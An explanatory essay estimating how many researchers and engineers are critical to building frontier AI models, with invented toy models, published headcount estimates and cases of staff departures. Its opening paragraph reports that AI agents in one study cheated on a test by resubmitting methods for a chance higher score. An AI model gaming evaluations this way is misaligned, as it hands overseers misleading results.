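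People also have to decide what the test should measure, and agents sometimes exploit a bad test. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The problem is worse for tasks that nobody can write a reliable test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that work on making AI systems safe includes many such tasks, and that both people and agents could miss systematic errors in the results.

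AI is making judgment more of a bottleneck in projects where results come slowly or are hard to score. This may not last, since Claude has become better at choosing the next step in a research session. But judgment about frontier training runs will be harder for AI systems to practise than coding. They can read the logs of every earlier run, but a lab starts only a few new ones a year.

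## How many people each answer makes critical

Labs still need people for the work that AI systems do badly, but it is unclear how many. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, thinks perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. A figure like this could count the people who work on one model (**project size**), the people in the world who could do that work (the **capable pool**), or the people whose loss would slow progress for some time (the **critical pool**).

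Project size, the capable pool and the lab's critical pool can differ widely. If a lab puts 200 people on a model and 2,000 others could do the same jobs, the project size is 200 and the capable pool is 2,200. The critical pool might be only 30, the number of its own people the lab would have trouble replacing.

### What the published figures count

Labs mostly talk about project size. In the April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, Sam Altman recalled that GPT-4 had taken "hundreds of people", according to Deciphr's notes on the conversation, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nick Joseph in May 2024, he managed a team of over 40 at Anthropic that worked only on pretraining. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of an interview with the model's pretraining lead, gives a headline figure of 200 researchers.

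Joseph's number is probably well out of date. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, so Joseph's team was roughly 4% to 13% of the company. By May 2026 Anthropic had around 3,000 employees (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*, an organization chart for The Information). At the same shares, the pretraining team would have about 125 to 400 people. But a company with many new customers may add sales staff faster than researchers, so the real number could easily be lower.

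Most research projects are much smaller than a pretraining run. According to the introduction to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's research lab has 500 people and 300 projects. That is fewer than two people per project on average, although one person may work on several.

Estimates of how many people could do the work vary much more. The Blaze quotes one from the entrepreneur Naveen Rao. Reuters asked eight sources in a May 2025 report, which Gulf Times reprinted. David Luan gave an estimate in his interview with Heath, and Altman gave CNBC a much higher one, which Fortune (2025) quotes.

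| Date | Source | Estimate | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reuters' sources, in Gulf Times | a few dozen to about 1,000 | people whose contributions could make or break a model |
| August 2025 | Luan, in Heath | under 150 | people he would trust with a giant compute budget |
| August 2025 | Luan, in Heath | about 500 more | very valuable contributors, if enough of the 150 are there too |
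| August 2025 | Altman, in Fortune | tens or hundreds of thousands | people capable of this kind of work |
| Undated | Rao, in The Blaze | a couple of hundred | people with the expertise to train the most advanced models |
| May 2026 | Mealha | perhaps a few hundred | people who can build frontier systems at scale |

Altman's estimate is more than 60 times Luan's figure of under 150, but both could be right because the two men were answering different questions. Luan counted people who had already learned from earlier training runs. Altman was estimating how many people are smart enough to make breakthroughs, and most of them have presumably never worked at a frontier lab.

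Both men also had reasons to prefer their own answers. Luan was defending very high pay, which he called rational because so few people know what they are doing. Altman was responding to rivals who had gone after "a few shiny names", so it suited him to say that many others could do the job. Mealha gives no source for his figure, and none of these people explains how they counted. The agreement on "a few hundred" is therefore weak evidence, since people in a small industry may be repeating one another's guesses. According to Gulf Today's *Recruitment of AI researchers grabs attention in US* (2025), Reuters had also been talking to recruiters, who mostly know the people labs already want.

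None of the estimates in the table directly measures the critical pool. Reuters' sources came closest, but someone whose work decided whether the last model succeeded may not be hard to replace on the next one. To estimate the critical pool, we need to know what happens when people leave, and that depends on which skill is scarce.

### If good ideas are scarce

A simple model shows what the loss of good researchers would do. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that progress depends on one important discovery, and that researcher i has a constant chance of making it at any moment, with an average rate of λᵢ discoveries a year. If the researchers work independently, their rates add up:

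λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N

The expected wait is 1/λ years. If people who hold a share s of the total rate stop work, the wait becomes

1/((1 − s)λ)

If the wait was two years, losing the people who account for half the rate would extend it to four years, while losing those who account for a tenth would add less than three months.

The number of people who account for half the rate of discovery depends on how unequal the researchers are. If 1,000 researchers are equally good, 500 of them account for half. But suppose 20 of them are each 49 times as likely to make the discovery as each of the other 980. Those 20 then have the same combined rate as everyone else (20 × 49 = 980), so losing them would double the wait. In late 2023 Altman wrote admiringly of "10,000x engineer/researchers". If that number were literal, one such person would have a higher rate than 1,000 ordinary researchers combined.

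Past discoveries can make researchers look more unequal in ability than they are. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each make important discoveries at a rate of 0.01 per decade. In a decade, about ten of them will make one, and outsiders will think those ten are exceptional. But the chance that anyone will make two is only about 5%. People with several major discoveries, such as Ilya Sutskever, are therefore much better evidence that some researchers are more productive than others. Even then, an early success brings better colleagues and more compute, which would help an ordinary researcher succeed again.

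In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Sutskever what would have happened to deep learning, the use of large neural networks, if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed that it would have come "maybe like a year" later, or at most a modest number of years.

Sutskever's reason casts doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. He said that GPUs would have kept improving and made neural networks easier to train. The chance of discovery therefore rises over time, even if researchers don't get cleverer.

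This makes a large difference to the delay. Suppose everyone's discovery rate doubles each year. If the people who account for half the total rate disappear, the others will reach the original total rate after one year. They are then where the full group was at the start, except that they might already have made the discovery, so the expected delay is less than a year. If the missing people accounted for 90% of the rate, catching up would take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years, so the expected delay would be less than that. These upper limits are close to Sutskever's guesses, although nobody knows whether the rate doubled each year.

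Sutskever admitted that his guess cannot be tested. It also concerns an idea whose ingredients were all available, and he said in the same interview that the transformer was obvious to almost no one. He pointed out that labs publish less than they used to, so rediscovery may take longer now. A year is a long time for a company racing its competitors, so the pioneers could have been critical for a year or two even if they were replaceable in the long run.

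The rates may not simply add up either. Researchers with similar training try similar things, so losing ten of them may do much less harm than losing the only person who thinks differently. Researchers who leave a lab also usually keep working somewhere else, so the lab loses their share of its discovery rate, but the field may lose very little.

### If training engineering is scarce

A shortage of engineers would work differently, because a large run needs many things to go right at once. The network has to work, the data has to arrive in the right order, faulty chips have to stay out of the job, and so on. As another invented example, suppose a run depends on 20 such functions, and each works with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that they all work is

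p²⁰

The run succeeds 82% of the time if each function is 99% reliable, but only 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable.

If each function is 95% reliable, a brilliant engineer who makes one of them perfect raises the run's chance of success from 36% to 38%. Improving every function to 96% raises it to 44%. If each function instead has a second person who would independently catch 95% of the first person's failures, each is 99.75% reliable and the whole run succeeds 95% of the time. So on this view, a lab should care more about having a good team with no gaps than about having a few exceptional people.

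The same calculation shows that a few departures can do great damage if they all affect one function. Suppose a rival hires the only three people who understand how the lab saves and restores its models, and the reliability of that function falls from 99% to 50%. The run's chance of success then drops from 82% to 41%, even if none of the three was exceptional.

The model is too pessimistic because it assumes every failure ends the run, when most failures only delay it. OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5, for example, began extremely slowly and sped up once engineers had fixed a few problems. If each of the 20 functions has a 5% chance of stopping work for two weeks, the expected delay is 20 × 5% × 2 = 2 weeks. The 36% is then the chance of finishing without a stop, and a lab with 95% reliability in each function will still produce a trained AI model, though possibly late.

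The functions are also not independent, since good management or a bad schedule may affect all of them. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, 95% reliability in each gives the run a 95% chance of success instead of 36%. But going by Luan's description of training, choices that are sensible on their own can interfere with one another, so a lab could have 20 working functions and still produce a poor model. It needs a few people who understand how the parts fit together, and they may be as hard to replace as any brilliant researcher.

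So the engineering view also leaves room for a different kind of star, someone who knows enough about many functions to see a conflict between two of them before it shows up in the training run.

### What happened when people left

Departures are a better test of these models than opinions. In December 2020, a small group that included Joseph left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's founders had done a lot of the early work on scaling laws, and that many of the people who built GPT-3 were at Anthropic by 2024. If anyone was critical to OpenAI in 2020, these people should have been. But OpenAI released GPT-4, the leading model of its time, in March 2023.

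This shows OpenAI could replace them within about two years, or do without them. It doesn't show that their departure did no harm, because GPT-4 might have come sooner if they had stayed. OpenAI also kept what the group had already discovered. The group built a second frontier lab, which suggests the field gained from the split even if OpenAI lost something.

At Amazon, by contrast, Luan left in February 2026 and the company later shut the AGI lab he had run (The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*). But Amazon was also making large job cuts and had moved its AGI work under a new executive, so it may have closed a lab that could have continued without him.

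Some people are critical to a lab because others follow them when they leave. Mealha thinks much of the strategic value of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, comes from her ability to attract top researchers. Her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, quickly drew former OpenAI staff. A lab that loses such a person may lose ten others as well. Neither model allows for this, because both treat people as leaving one at a time or in a group chosen in advance. Such a person may also have made no recent discovery and may not know how to restart a training job.

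### How each pool grows

People outside a lab can learn its ideas from papers, from its products, and from staff who change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

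People who change jobs can spread unpublished knowledge. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that rival labs tried to keep their researchers with very high pay and strict noncompetes, contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic's pretraining team to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026)). People like him bring experience from several places, but he may have brought few recent secrets because he had been running his own education company since 2024.

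Copying an idea still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's method immediately would need to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from finding out what works. A leading lab can also learn from its followers, especially if they publish their models, so copying doesn't necessarily help the followers catch up.

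Because of all this, the number of people who can use an idea grows much faster than the number who can produce the next one. The AlphaFold team knew its target was reachable, but someone trying to invent a method for continual learning doesn't know whether any particular approach will work. Reading about earlier successes gives only limited practice at choosing among approaches that may all fail.

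Engineering skill spreads partly through tools, but engineers still learn how a very large training run behaves mostly by working on one. The number of experienced people therefore depends on how many of these runs labs carry out and how many people can usefully work on each.

Luan thinks the second number will stay small. He told Heath that training has some of the worst diseconomies of scale he has seen, meaning that extra people get in one another's way and each adds less. He compared it to a sports team, which needs ten of the best players rather than a hundred average ones. He expects many more people to learn to do meaningful work on models, but thinks the number working on the best-funded projects will be somewhat capped.

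Luan finds it counterintuitive that very few people know how to train a frontier model, yet a junior person can reach the frontier in three or four years. A shortage of places to learn may explain both facts. If the work were too hard for most people, newcomers should take much longer.

The pool could grow quickly. Suppose six labs each have 200 people in pretraining and a fifth of them leave each year. Even if the teams don't grow, the labs would take in 6 × 200 × 1/5 = 240 newcomers a year, and many of the people who left would still know how to do the job. Within three years, 720 more people would have some experience of a frontier run, which is more than Luan's estimate for 2025. Not all of them would be good enough to lead one, and some of the experience would be out of date.

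Plenty of people might apply. Luan says that newcomers from physics and quantitative finance become useful very quickly, and Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists "who learn fast". The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of AI specialists graduating from American colleges was growing, though demand, which it could assess only to a limited extent, seemed to be growing even faster. Most of those graduates are far from able to run a frontier training job, but they make Altman's large number more plausible as a count of people who could learn to.

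### Why a few people could retrain GPT-4

Alex Paino, a member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, estimated that the company could now retrain GPT-4 with 5 to 10 people, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's video about GPT-4.5. GPT-4 had taken hundreds of people, so by his estimate the number needed had fallen by a factor of at least 20 in about two years.

The figure of 5 to 10 people applies to retraining GPT-4, not to building the next frontier model. People retraining GPT-4 would know in advance that the project could succeed and roughly how good the result should be. They would not need to come up with new methods or run most of the experiments, since their colleagues had already done so, and they could use software that OpenAI had written for a much larger model. The headcount leaves out the hundreds of people who worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, whose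 work they would be relying on.

GPT-4.5 had no such head start. Its pretraining took hundreds of people over several years, and, as Tootoonchian said, OpenAI couldn't reuse GPT-4's systems unchanged. More chips brought more failures and more kinds of failure, so the engineers couldn't rely on their existing fixes.

Suppose that in the invented run with 20 functions, good software has made 16 of them 99.9% reliable for an old model, while the other four still depend on people and are 95% reliable. The run would succeed about 80% of the time with a very small team. If the next model is so much larger that eight of the 16 automated functions need new methods and fall back to 95%, the success rate would drop to about 54%. The lab would then need people for 12 functions instead of four, as well as researchers to decide what the new model should be.

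Paino's estimate is also little help in judging how many people are capable of the work. OpenAI would presumably choose the 5 to 10 from its best people, and they would have the company's code, data and chips. An equally talented group without these would probably need many more people and much more time.

It does show that much of the skill needed for one generation of models ends up in software and written procedures, so a person who was critical to GPT-4 in 2022 may not be critical today, even if she is just as good.

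### A range for each answer

With enough assumptions, each view gives a rough size for the field's critical pool. For the ideas view, the estimate assumes that about 1,000 people are trying to find the next important method, that their rates of success are constant and add up, and that nobody outside the group could replace them within two years. The critical pool is then the smallest group that accounts for half the total rate. It is 20 people if each of them is 49 times as productive as each of the others, and 500 if everyone is equally productive.

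For the engineering view, suppose that three to six labs are at the frontier, that each depends on 20 functions, and that each function needs two to five experienced people whom the lab couldn't replace within a year. Suppose also that nobody covers two functions. The smallest total is 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 people and the largest is 6 × 20 × 5 = 600. For a single lab, the range is 40 to 100. If AI systems or better tools handled half of the functions, all of these estimates would halve.

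People who think the two skills can't be separated will count as critical only those who have both. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one in five is excellent at finding and judging ideas, and one in five is excellent at training engineering. If the two skills are unrelated, 1,000 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 40 people have both. If everyone who is excellent at one is also excellent at the other, the number is 200.

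| What is scarce | Assumption behind the low figure | Assumption behind the high figure | Critical pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 20 people hold half the discovery rate | all 1,000 researchers are equal | 20 to 500 |
| Training engineering | three labs, two people per function | six labs, five people per function | 120 to 600 |
| People with both skills | the skills are unrelated | the same people have both | 40 to 200 |

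If compute is the limit, the critical pool could be very small. Suppose a lab has chips for 10 large trials a month and enough staff to prepare 15. It could lose a third of its staff, spread evenly across jobs, and still keep the chips busy, so nobody would be critical until more had left. This assumes the remaining staff choose equally good trials and use the chips equally well.

The ranges in the table depend most on the assumption about replacement. If Altman is right that tens of thousands of people could do this work, and labs could find and train them within a few months, every range would shrink towards zero. If replacing someone takes three or four years, as Luan's account suggests, the ranges are more reasonable, though the figures of 20 functions and 20 unusually productive researchers are still invented.

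The ranges overlap so much that a headcount can't show which skill is scarce. Luan's figure of under 150 people, for example, fits all three rows of the table. The answers differ on which losses would hurt a lab. On the ideas view, a lab should worry about losing a few unusually productive people, whom it may not be able to identify in advance. On the engineering view, it should worry about any function that only two or three people understand, however ordinary those people seem.

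"A few hundred" is about right for the number of people who worked on GPT-4, and Luan's and Rao's guesses make it a reasonable estimate of how many could lead or anchor a frontier training run in 2025. Probably many more could learn to do so within a few years. OpenAI would need far fewer to retrain GPT-4, and the number that any one lab would struggle to replace is probably also below a few hundred.
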